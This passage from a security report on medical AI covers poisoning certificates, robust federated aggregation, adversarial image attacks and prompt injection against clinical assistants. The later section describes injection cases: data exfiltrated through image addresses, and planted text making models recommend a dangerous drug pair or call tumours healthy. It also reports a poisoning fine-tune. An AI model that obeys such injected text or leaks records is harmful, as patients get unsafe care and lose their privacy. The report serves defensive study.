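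The strength of these guarantees depends heavily on the difficulty of the task. Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on the harder CIFAR-10 photographs. Chest X-rays are probably closer in difficulty to the photographs. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificates by reusing each record in several models, but *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that neither scheme leaves much room for improvement. It conjectures that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, no method can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned records in a training set of N. If this is right, large gains would have to come from models that learn from fewer examples.

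An attack with more poisoned images than the certificate covers may still fail. The proof assumes that one poisoned image is enough to take over a model, but attacks in the backdoor experiments mostly needed dozens or hundreds. If 250 poisoned images were assigned at random to 250 parts, they would reach about 158 parts, most of which would get only one or two images. An attacker who knew the hash function could instead change a few pixels in each image until it landed in a chosen part, and could put about seven images into each of the 36 parts needed to overturn the vote. Adding a secret key to the hash would prevent this without weakening the certificate.

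The hospital could get much more protection from the method by splitting the data by account, so that all of one technician's images go into the same part. An insider who spread 250 new images over 13 accounts would then affect at most 13 votes, and the 160 to 90 result would stand. This protection depends on access controls that tie each account to one person. It also doesn't extend to old images that the insider relabels or removes, since those may be in many parts. The models would also differ more, because a technician at a children's clinic would supply nearly all the data for one of them.

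Voting adds little computation to training, since each model is trained on only a small part of the data. But the hospital has to run 250 models on every new X-ray.

Researchers can also derive certificates from differential privacy. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derived stronger certificates for DP-SGD than earlier work did, but its tests, too, used MNIST and CIFAR-10.

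### Combining updates from several hospitals

In each round of federated learning, every hospital trains the shared model on its own patients' data and sends the coordinator an update, which lists the resulting changes to the model's parameters. The coordinator usually averages the updates, so one malicious hospital can move the average as far as it likes. *Secure yet fragile* planted backdoors this way in shared models for medical images. With plain averaging, the trigger worked up to 99.93% of the time on one dataset and 100% on another.

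Suppose five hospitals send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 10 for one parameter, and the last hospital is malicious. The mean is 2.8. Robust aggregation replaces it with a calculation that one extreme value can't dominate:

- **Median.** The coordinator takes the middle value, 1.0.
- **Trimmed mean.** It drops the highest and lowest values and averages the other three, which gives 1.03.
- **Krum.** It picks the single update closest to its neighbours. With five hospitals and one assumed attacker, each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to the two nearest others. An update of 1.0 scores 0.01, those of 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02, and the malicious one scores about 160. Krum therefore returns 1.0.

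A real update contains thousands or millions of numbers. The median and trimmed mean treat each number separately, so the result can mix values from different hospitals. Krum instead keeps one hospital's whole update and discards the rest.

These rules need enough honest participants. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, points out that medical collaborations typically connect three to six hospitals, while researchers usually test the rules on 20 to 100 artificial participants. ("Byzantine" participants are those that may behave in any way.) Krum requires at least 2f + 3 hospitals to withstand f attackers, so it can't protect a group of four from even one. The 50 hospitals in the earlier example could meet that requirement with up to 23 attackers.

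Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026), in *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, tested the median on a model that turns MRI scans into artificial CT scans for planning radiotherapy. Four centres trained the model, and a fifth supplied only test patients. The researchers replaced one centre's training images with noise. With averaging, the error at the fifth centre rose from 107 to 787 Hounsfield units (the CT density scale). With the median, it rose only to 131.

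### Honest hospitals that look malicious

A filter that reduces the influence of unusual updates also reduces the influence of hospitals with unusual patients. If the fifth hospital in the example had been a children's hospital with an honest update of 3.0, the median would still have been 1.0, and the shared model would have learned little from that hospital's data.

Malkani measured how much influence robust rules leave each contributor, using real divisions of medical data between four or six institutions. In a heart disease dataset, the smallest contributor, a Swiss hospital with 30 training patients, sent the updates furthest from the others. The unweighted robust rules gave it between 49% and 66% of its normal influence. In a skin image dataset, the largest centre, which held 53.4% of the data, sent the furthest updates, and the median cut its influence to 48% of an equal share. The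 rules can therefore discount the hospital whose data would add the most to the shared model.

Krum did worst. On a breast cancer dataset, it chose the update from the smallest group, 40 Canadian patients, 4.4 times as often as it would have if it had chosen every group equally. The model's score for ranking patients by survival was 69.0 with Krum, compared with 82.0 with averaging. *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* recommends Krum for "balanced performance", which looks like poor advice for a small group of dissimilar hospitals.

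Giving large hospitals more weight improves accuracy when all of them are honest, but it can let one of them control the result. A weighted median is the value at which the hospitals' combined weight passes 50%, so the skin centre with 53.4% of the data decided every result alone. The table shows how accuracy changed when that centre attacked. A hospital that turns malicious stops supplying useful data, so Malkani also trained without the centre to separate the effect of that loss from the effect of the attack. The accuracy figures count every type of skin lesion equally, however common it is.

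| Rule for combining updates | Accuracy with no attack | Points lost with the centre's data | Further change from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 49.6% | 10.6 | −8.5 |
| Median | 44.3% | 7.5 | −3.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 46.5% | 9.1 | −2.3 |
| Krum | 23.2% | 7.2 | +5.7 |
| Centred clipping | 49.4% | 10.4 | −2.9 |
| Weighted mean | 54.8% | 15.9 | −17.6 |
| Weighted median | 48.9% | 11.4 | −25.1 |

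That comparison shows that most of the median's decline came from the missing data, not the attack. Centred clipping, which shortens any update that lies too far from a reference point, offered the best compromise. It barely reduced performance when all the hospitals were honest. When the largest hospital attacked, the attack itself lowered performance by at most 2.9 points on the skin and heart datasets, but by 8.7 points on the breast cancer data.

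Malkani used simple models and attacks meant to degrade their overall performance. None of the attacks planted a backdoor, which would leave ordinary accuracy intact, so the results don't show how well these rules would stop one.

Averaging the hospitals' updates in small groups before applying the filter could make its inputs more alike. Malkani notes that four hospitals are too few for this, and that six would leave only three groups.

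### Staying within the normal spread

A careful attacker sends an update that no filter would flag as extreme. Suppose four honest hospitals send 0.6, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4, which have a median of 1.0, and the attacker sends 0.7. The median of all five values falls to 0.9. The trimmed mean also falls to 0.9, because trimming the lowest and highest values removes an honest hospital's 0.6 and keeps the attacker's 0.7. The attacker can repeat this small shift for every parameter in every round.

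Malkani tried a version of this on the heart data, with each number in the malicious update one standard deviation from the honest average. Under plain averaging, the worst-served honest hospital lost about 0.3 points of accuracy, which is within the margin of error. With the median as a defence, it lost 9.5 points. This attack was the mildest of those tested on average, so a hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would probably have missed it. Malkani therefore recommends checking each hospital's results separately.

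Raggio and colleagues found the same problem with weak noise. When the poisoned centre's images contained 10% noise, the median no longer consistently outperformed averaging, possibly because this noise resembles ordinary differences between scanners. An error of that size could pass a visual check and still distort a radiation dose.

The insider at one of the 50 hospitals might not need to make the hospital's update look normal, because nearly 99% of the data behind it is clean. Abtahi considers robust aggregation inadequate against attackers who tune their updates to stay within the legitimate range. Malkani's results suggest that robust aggregation is still worth using against faulty equipment and crude sabotage.

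### Why secure aggregation gets in the way

A hospital's update can reveal something about its patients, so many federated systems use secure aggregation to hide it from the coordinator. *Federated learning for privacy-preserving ophthalmic artificial intelligence* calls secure aggregation a practical baseline for deployed systems. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts.

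| Hospital | True update | Secret numbers added or subtracted | What the coordinator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | +7, +2 | 10.0 |
| B | 1.1 | −7, +4 | −1.9 |
| C (malicious) | 10.0 | −2, −4 | 4.0 |
| Total | 12.1 | 0 | 12.1 |

The secret numbers cancel in the total, so the coordinator can still calculate the mean. But it can't find the median or the outlier, because the masked values are unrelated to the true ones, and in this example the malicious update looks like the middle one.

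Raggio and colleagues found that secure aggregation reduced a near-perfect membership inference attack to roughly chance level or worse, with no loss of image quality. They describe secure aggregation and the median as complementary defences, but they tested the two separately. A coordinator that receives only the total of the hospitals' updates cannot compute the median of the individual updates, so the hospitals would need a more elaborate protocol to both hide their updates and filter them.

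Adding noise to each update before it leaves the hospital also protects patients, but it creates a similar problem. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Privacy My Cloak* that privacy noise can hide poisoned updates from the filters. In theory, this kind of privacy, resistance to malicious participants and a close fit to the training data also conflict with one another. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) proved in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* that the conflict does not always extend to the gap between a model's errors on training data and on new data. Adding noise widens that gap when the noise is weak but narrows it when the noise is already strong, though a model with a narrow gap can still do badly on both kinds of data.

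Most proposed remedies for secure aggregation use zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about hidden data without revealing the data. In *Armadillo* (2025), each participant proves that no number in its hidden update exceeds a set size. If the limit in the five-hospital example were 2, the attacker could raise the mean to only 1.2 instead of 2.8. The limit would not stop an update of 0.7, which is within the allowed size.

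*ByzSFL* (2025) supports more selective filters. The hospitals themselves calculate how much weight each update should get, and prove that they followed the formula. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), the coordinator does the filtering. It compares the directions of the updates, excludes those that differ too much, and publishes a proof that it applied the rule correctly. The proof doesn't reveal which updates the coordinator rejected or how many, so an attacker can't use the rejections to learn how much a malicious update can differ before it is excluded.

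These proofs take computing power, and *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that practical systems keep the statements to be proved simple to limit the computation participants must do. The proofs also have the weaknesses of the rule they enforce, so a hospital with unusual patients can still lose its influence. And a hospital can follow the training procedure exactly, prove that it did, and still send an update calculated from 250 false labels. The other 49 hospitals have to rely on that hospital's access controls and screening to keep those labels out.

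## Adversarial inputs to diagnostic and scoring models

Clean training data does not protect a model from an altered input, so the next layer of controls either checks each new X-ray, claim or application for alterations or prepares the model to handle altered ones.

### How a small change flips a prediction

Training software uses gradients to adjust a model's parameters. An attacker can calculate a gradient for the pixels instead and leave the parameters alone. The simplest attack is

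x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and L the size of the model's error. The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the error. The formula uses only that direction and changes every pixel by the same small amount ε. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes a stronger attack that takes many such steps while keeping the total change small.

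Many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of an X-ray's 50,000 pixel values by a weight of 0.001 or −0.001, adds the results and classifies the X-ray as urgent if the total is above zero. Pixel values range from 0 to 1. An attacker who lowers every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01 reduces the total by 50,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.5. An X-ray that scored 0.4 would then score −0.1 and be classified as routine. Random changes of the same size would typically move the total by only about 0.002, because most of them would cancel out.

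The same calculation works on signals such as electrocardiograms, which are series of voltages. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* notes that linear models are vulnerable too, so a simpler model isn't necessarily safer. Tables have far fewer values, and many, such as diagnosis codes, can't change by a tiny amount, so an attacker instead looks for a permitted combination of entries that produces the desired answer.

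Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, show why accurate medical models respond to patterns that people can't see. They altered training images imperceptibly so that a model assigned each one to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled each image with that class. A radiologist would have seen ordinary images with unreliable labels. A new model trained only on this set still scored 81.6% on unaltered chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing would score 50%. The invisible patterns carry diagnostic information, so models learn to use them in ordinary training, and an attacker can reverse them.

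### Medical models under attack

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues attacked models that detect diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and melanoma. They also tested visible patches, which an attacker can add to any image without recalculating them. The table shows the models' accuracy.

| Input | Eye photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
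|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible change, attacker has the model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible change, attacker has a similar model | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Calculated patch, attacker has a similar model | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch taken from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) described who might want to manipulate the inputs to medical models. A doctor could alter a photograph so that an insurer's software approves an operation. A drug company could alter scans taken after treatment to make a trial succeed. A well-meaning doctor might word a record to get a patient pain relief that an algorithm would otherwise refuse. The article reported that nobody had yet found such sophisticated attacks in health care, though doctors and hospitals commonly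 shaped their billing to suit insurers' software.

Newer models remain vulnerable unless developers train them to resist. Mouton and colleagues' ordinary models scored close to 0% under attack on all five medical image sets they tested. Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMed-R1*, tested models that answer questions about medical images. Fine-tuning raised one model's accuracy from 78.0% to 95.4%, but an attack on the images then cut it to 26.1%. The same attack method left the version without fine-tuning at 59.5%. A hospital that chose between the two by their ordinary test scores would have picked the one that did worse under attack. (Such models are also open to prompt injection through images.)

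Keeping a model secret gives limited protection. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a single change calculated using one model also reduced the accuracy of six others. *When Background Matters* (2026) reports an attack that transferred to closed commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and a medical model, both of which reason step by step, resisted the attack better than general-purpose models did. Finlayson and colleagues had expected attacks to transfer easily in medicine because many developers start from the same few pretrained networks.

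### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training attacks the model while it learns. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and E is the average over the data. For each image, the software searches for the change δ that causes the largest error. It then adjusts the parameters θ to reduce that error, and repeats. This takes much more computation than ordinary training. Mouton and colleagues, for example, ran ten attack steps for each change they trained on. Mądry and colleagues found that a model needs to be considerably larger to resist strong attacks than to classify ordinary images.

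Adversarial training works fairly well on medical images. Mouton and colleagues' adversarially trained models scored 57% to 74% under attack, and Pramana and colleagues raised their model's score from 26.1% to 82.3%. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) reports that this training almost completely stopped small changes from fooling a CT model. Training the model against attacks on its classifications also made it better at locating abnormalities when it was under attack.

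This defense also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, because the model learns to ignore fragile but useful patterns. Pramana and colleagues' model lost 2.7 percentage points. Mouton and colleagues' models lost between 2 and 12 points, with the largest loss on tissue slides, where accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%.

Whether that is worth paying depends on how many images attackers alter. In Pramana and colleagues' test, adversarial training gained 56.2 points on attacked images and lost 2.7 on the rest. If attackers alter a share f of all images, training raises overall accuracy only when

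56.2 × f > 2.7 × (1 − f),

which means f must be above about 4.5%. For the tissue slides, the break-even share is between 14% and 18%. Nobody is likely to alter 1 in 20 X-rays inside a hospital, but a dishonest clinic might alter a much larger share of the images it sends to an insurer. The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad, which they aren't.

Adversarial training may also help the hospital with degraded images, which are a much more common problem than attacks. When Mouton and colleagues blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded the test images, adversarially trained models did better than ordinary models on every set except the pneumonia X-rays. On retinal scans, they scored 60.9%, compared with 27.7% for ordinary models. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) tested 40 kinds of image damage and found that one general-purpose model's performance on medical questions dropped by 54%.

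Adversarial training protects only against changes like those in S. A model trained on faint changes to every pixel has not learned to ignore a bright patch in one corner. Pramana and colleagues tested one family of attacks, and only on the images, so their 82.3% may not hold against others. Even so, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) observes that attackers eventually broke every type of defence that relied on tests instead of proofs, except adversarial training.

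### Certifying a prediction with noise

Randomized smoothing comes with a proof. The software makes many copies of an X-ray, adds different random noise to each, asks the model to label them all and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change smaller than R can alter the result, where

R = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

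σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is the probability that the model gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose σ is 0.5, the model calls 90% of the copies urgent and it calls the other 10% routine. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so

R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

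The proof relies on the noise being large compared with the attacker's change. Altering the X-ray by a distance d moves all the noisy copies by d, but the old and new sets of possible copies still largely overlap. In the worst case, the share labelled urgent falls to Φ(1.28 − d ÷ 0.5), where Φ converts the result back into a share. The share is 75% for a change of 0.3 and 50% for a change of 0.64, at which point the runner-up label could have an equal share.

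The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixels. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of 163 out of 255 grey levels in one pixel, or 5 levels in each of 1,000 pixels. Mouton and colleagues' attacks could change every pixel by up to 4 levels. In a 32×32 grey image, that adds up to at most 0.50, which is within the certified radius. In a 224×224 grey image, it can reach 3.5, more than five times the radius. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images stay recognisable under stronger noise, so the hospital could raise σ, but strong noise might hide the thin line that marks the edge of a collapsed lung.

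Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, show how quickly accuracy falls as the guarantee grows.

| Size of change covered | Images with a correct, certified label | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The method also takes a lot of computing because the software must estimate the probabilities from samples. According to *RRISE* (2026), Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 noisy copies per image, and certifying 50,000 images would take over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. That is nearly two minutes per image, so a hospital that takes 1,000 X-rays a day would need about 30 processor-hours daily. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) cuts the time nearly tenfold and certifies more images. For large models that answer questions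 about images, Pramana and colleagues still consider certification too computationally demanding for realistic medical workloads.

A certificate guarantees only that the label won't change, so if the model wrongly classifies 90% of the noisy copies as routine, the method certifies the wrong label.

### Signing images at the scanner

The hospital can also stop altered images from reaching the model. Finlayson and colleagues proposed in *Science* that each device store a hash of an image at the moment of capture. The scanner could sign that hash, just as the clinic signs its training images, and the triage software could check the signature before scoring the X-ray. Any image that fails the check goes to a radiologist without a score. This catches any alteration made after the scanner signs the hash, without lowering the model's accuracy.

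Checks on input data have to start at the device that supplies it. In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) examined 15 AI medical devices and judged 11 of them vulnerable to false data, based on known weaknesses in connected equipment. An attacker might get in through an image archive, an endoscope camera or a phone without touching the AI device. Some diabetes apps accept glucose readings from a meter through the cloud and also let patients type them in. A digital signature from the meter could protect the readings sent through the cloud but not those typed in by patients.

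Signatures can't detect a change made before capture. In one of Finlayson and colleagues' hypothetical cases, an eye doctor sticks a calculated patch on the camera lens, so every photograph shows disease and still has a valid hash. A doctor can also hold the camera at a favourable angle. Regular photographs of a known test target would probably reveal the patch, but not the angle.

### Fields an attacker can't change

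Attackers often control only part of an input. *Fast Facial Landmark Detection and Applications* (2021) cites an attack that fools a face detector with stickers on the cheeks or a medical mask. The wearer can't alter the rest of the scene or the photograph on file, and requiring people to uncover their faces removes the stickers or mask. The software should refuse to verify anyone whose face it can't detect.

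In credit scoring, a lender can use the same division to limit how much applicants can gain by lying. For example, a lender might approve applicants who score at least 600 points, based on repayment history from a credit bureau and the applicant's stated income and time in the current job. If the lender limits how much the stated answers count, so that lying can add at most 20 points, nobody whose true score is below 580 can get approved by lying. The lender then only has to check documents for applicants who score between 600 and 619, because anyone with 620 or more would qualify without the 20 points.

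This guarantee needs no noise or special training, but it is straightforward only when each answer adds its own points to the score. In a more complex model, a false income might also change how much the repayment history counts. The limit also makes the score less accurate if honest answers about income predict repayment well.

Plausibility rules reject values that can't be right, such as a body temperature of 60°C, and combinations of values that are inconsistent. They narrow the attacker's options but can't catch false values that are plausible. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) studies attacks that change patients' answers but must keep them medically plausible, which such rules would miss.

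Some attacks contain no false values. Finlayson and colleagues describe advice from the Endocrine Society, a medical association, not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers are likely to reject that combination. The society advises doctors to list the conditions that make up the syndrome instead, such as high blood pressure. Every code on the claim is true, so a rule that checks each code individually would not flag it.

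### Measurements instead of verdicts

A model that outputs only "urgent" or "routine" gives the hospital little to check. Abtahi argues for constrained designs, in which the model must produce measurements that people can verify. Dynasmile, for example, is an orthodontic system that turns a video of a smile into 13 points on the face and teeth, then calculates eight measurements from them. A point outside the face or an impossible combination of measurements would reveal a fault. Abtahi's argument is about poisoning and was not tested, but it applies equally to altered inputs.

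In *Adversarial Heart Attack*, Bortsova, Dubost and colleagues (2021) attacked a network that outlines the heart, lungs and collarbones on chest X-rays. They made it draw the heart as a heart symbol by changing each pixel by at most 2% of the brightness range. Across 20 X-rays, the outlines matched the intended shape by 97.8% on average. A simple check of the heart's shape would catch these outlines.

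The same method could also make the heart's outline somewhat larger or smaller, and a check might miss the change. Doctors commonly suspect that a heart is enlarged when it is more than half as wide as the chest. A heart 15.6 cm wide in a chest 30 cm wide has a ratio of 0.52. An attack that makes the outline 10% narrower lowers the ratio to 0.47, which looks healthy and breaks no anatomical rule. Models that locate anatomical points are also vulnerable, according to *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023).

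Constrained designs still make the attacker's job harder. Bortsova and colleagues could reshape the network's outline of the heart only with full access to the network. When they calculated the changes to the X-ray using a second network of the same design, trained on mostly the same X-rays, the attack failed completely. Attempts to make the outline much larger sometimes failed too, because the network did not extend it into areas that looked like lung. A radiologist can also notice when an outline drawn over the X-ray cuts through the heart, but cannot check a bare urgency score against the image in this way.

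### Why not just change the report?

An insider who can alter an X-ray on its way to the triage model could probably also edit the radiologist's report, swap in another patient's image or move the patient down the queue, none of which requires crafting an adversarial input. This is a strong objection to worrying about adversarial attacks on the hospital's own model. In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, Finlayson (2019) also thinks it unlikely that people will use these attacks to hurt patients, and notes that few seem motivated to hack pacemakers, although researchers have known how for over a decade.

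The objection is much weaker when the attacker and the model belong to different organisations. A skin doctor who wants an insurer to pay for removing a mole can't edit the insurer's decision, but does supply the photograph. Sending a picture of someone else's melanoma would be simpler than calculating an adversarial change, but the insurer could detect the swap by comparing the picture with the patient's earlier ones or searching for duplicates, because skin photographs, X-rays and retinal images are often as distinctive as fingerprints. An adversarial change preserves those distinctive features. Finlayson adds that many doctors who would never send a fake image might rotate a real one, or pick the most favourable of several.

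Adversarial inputs are more useful when software makes the decision, because nobody looks at the claims it approves. By 2019, US insurers were already using machine learning for first decisions on claims, and hospitals were spending up to $99,000 per physician each year on billing. But Finlayson could find no insurer that used image models to approve claims, and called attacks on such models hypothetical. There was therefore a stronger case for defending billing codes and application forms than for defending images.

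### Matching the defence to the attacker

| Attacker | What the attacker can change | Where to start | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital insider or network intruder | The X-ray after capture | Signatures from the scanner | Images from a compromised scanner |
| Clinic sending images to an insurer | The image, the camera angle and the choice of image | Signing cameras, adversarial training and human review of borderline claims | A favourable angle or selection |
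| Applicant for credit | Stated answers | Limits on unverified answers and document checks | Forged documents |
| Person being identified by face | Clothing, make-up and masks | Rules on face coverings and supervised capture | Subtle make-up |
| Intruder on a glucose monitor's connection | Readings sent to the app | Signed readings and checks for sudden jumps | Readings from a compromised sensor |

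Randomized smoothing makes most sense for an organisation that can't trace where its images come from, needs a guarantee against small changes to them and can accept lower accuracy. The hospital can trace its images, because the X-rays its triage model reads come from the network's own scanners. It should therefore put signatures first, and adversarial training is worth adding only if it also helps with the blurred and badly exposed X-rays the hospital already gets.

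## Prompt injection in assistants that read personal records

The hospital network can sign its own X-rays at the scanner, but its records assistant has to read letters from people outside the network. An attacker may need only one sentence in a letter to mislead the assistant, with no calculation required.

### Why a model confuses instructions with data

When a doctor asks for a summary, the software joins the operator's instructions, the doctor's question and the patient's documents into one sequence of tokens. The model then calculates a probability for each possible next token:

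P(next token | instructions, question, documents).

Any token in the model's input can affect its output. Special markers show where each part of the input starts, and developers train models to give the operator's part priority. But models learn that priority from examples, and it can fail on a letter unlike them. Programmers largely fixed a similar weakness in databases by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Ordinary language models have no such separation, so *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes prompt injection as a structural feature of these systems rather than a bug that a developer can fix.

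Medical documents make the problem harder because they are full of legitimate instructions. "Stop metformin two days before the scan" is meant for the patient, and "please don't mention the biopsy until I have spoken to her" is meant for colleagues. The assistant should report the first and perhaps respect the second, but ignore a line telling it to leave out an allergy. To tell them apart, it needs to know who wrote each one and what that person is entitled to ask for, because the wording alone doesn't distinguish them.

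### Private records, untrusted text and a way out

The harm an injection can do depends on what the assistant can reach. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, calls the most dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. An attacker can use an assistant with all three to steal records. If any one is missing, the theft fails, although the assistant may still give wrong answers. Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, the third property also includes the ability to change things, and an unsupervised agent should have at most two of the three.

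The hospital's assistant has to read both private records and referral letters, so the remaining option is to remove its means of sending data out.

An assistant that can't send email may still leak data by displaying a picture from the web, a route that is easy to overlook. A malicious document can include instructions to put patient data into the picture's address. When the doctor's screen requests the picture, the data goes to the attacker. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Labs reported a flaw of this general kind, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads its users' emails and files. The attack worked without the victim clicking on anything. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw, and Willison had already seen similar attacks on a dozen other products. EchoLeak shows that the attack works on a widely used office assistant, but researchers reported it, so it isn't evidence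 that anyone lost data.

Health care has had leaks through AI agents, though the published cases did not start with an injection. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a 2024 incident in Ontario in which a meeting assistant made by Otter joined a hospital doctors' meeting through an old recurring invitation. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the list, some of whom no longer worked there. Nobody attacked the assistant, but it had private data and permission to send email. Requiring someone to approve each outgoing message would probably have prevented the leak.

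Such agents are spreading quickly. In a survey of 250 health care security and AI officials for the security company Imprivata, 28% said their organisations already used AI agents in production and another 44% were testing them. The survey also found that 72% said staff were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department, and a hospital can't restrict an agent it doesn't know about. Imprivata sells access controls, so it has an interest in the result.

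### Experiments with medical models

Researchers have tested prompt injection on medical tasks several times, but they put the malicious text in different places, and its location determines which defence could help.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, put the attack in the operator's own instructions. They gave models 200 summaries of real hospital discharge notes and asked them to recommend drugs and diagnostic tests and to advise on COVID-19 vaccination. The attack added a line to the instructions, such as one telling the model to include ibuprofen and warfarin in every case, a combination that can cause serious bleeding.

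| Model | Recommended the dangerous pair: normal | Attacked | Recommended the vaccine: normal | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.5% | 80.6% | 100% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 61.2% | 88.1% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.0% | 86.0% | 99.5% | 2.5% |
| PMC-Llama 13B | 2.5% | 11.4% | 36.0% | 11.9% |

Yang and colleagues found that PMC-Llama, a model trained on medical text, was bad at following instructions of any kind, which would explain why it looks like the safest of the four models in the drug results.

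Models are designed to obey their operator's instructions, so this experiment provides little evidence about how they respond to instructions in letters from outside. It better represents an attack by a dishonest vendor, or by an intruder who edits an unsigned prompt template. Yang and colleagues recommend that users be able to see the whole prompt. A signature covering the template would also reveal the intruder's edit.

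Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on up to 1,000 harmful answers. GPT-4o trained this way recommended the dangerous drug pair for 60.2% of patients, yet scored 80.2% on a standard set of medical exam questions, compared with 80.8% for a version trained on clean answers. The attack grew stronger as the poisoned share rose, and for some tasks it kept growing until that share reached about 75%. Souly and colleagues' backdoors needed a far smaller share, but they relied on a rare trigger, which Yang and colleagues' attack did not use.

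In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) added malicious text to the patient's own messages, as a corrupted browser extension could. They ran 12 invented cases three times on each of three small commercial models, with and without the attack. Some added texts used the patient's details to argue for a treatment, and others cited invented studies or guidelines. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 attacked conversations (94.4%) and in 4 of 108 normal ones. Two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety, the unsafe recommendation persisted in 69.4% of the attacked conversations.

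The team then tried the most dangerous case, thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy, on three larger models, five times each. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug every time, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so four times. Five runs of one case are too few to rank the models. Someone who controls a patient's browser could also rewrite the answer on the screen without any injection. But the models accepted invented evidence when it came in the right format, which matters for hospitals because an attacker can put the same evidence in a letter.

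The experiment closest to the hospital's problem is in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked four models to describe 18 images of confirmed tumours, including scans, photographs and tissue slides, and added an instruction to say that the organ looked healthy. In most versions, they wrote the instruction into the image itself or into the image shown just before it, sometimes in tiny or very faint letters. An outside radiology practice could send the hospital such an image on a disc. The table shows how often the models missed the tumour across 594 attacks.

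| Model | Missed without an attack | Missed with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Injected text in faint letters worked about as well as text in bold ones on GPT-4o and Reka Core but much less well on the two Claude models. Clusmann and colleagues also tested two defences. They told the models to answer ethically, and they had a second copy of the model look for malicious content and correct the first answer. The ethical instruction cut successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but neither defence helped the other three models, even in combination. The second copy reads the same injected text as the first, so it can fail for the same reason.

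An experiment with video gave similar results. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, overlaid false captions on 100 surgical clips. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 80% of questions correctly without an attack, 71% when the caption appeared only briefly near the start and 50% when it stayed on screen throughout. Asking models to reason step by step did not reliably help. When the caption denied any bleeding, step-by-step reasoning raised one model's accuracy from 42% to 67% and lowered another's from 50% to 37%.

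### False evidence in the search results

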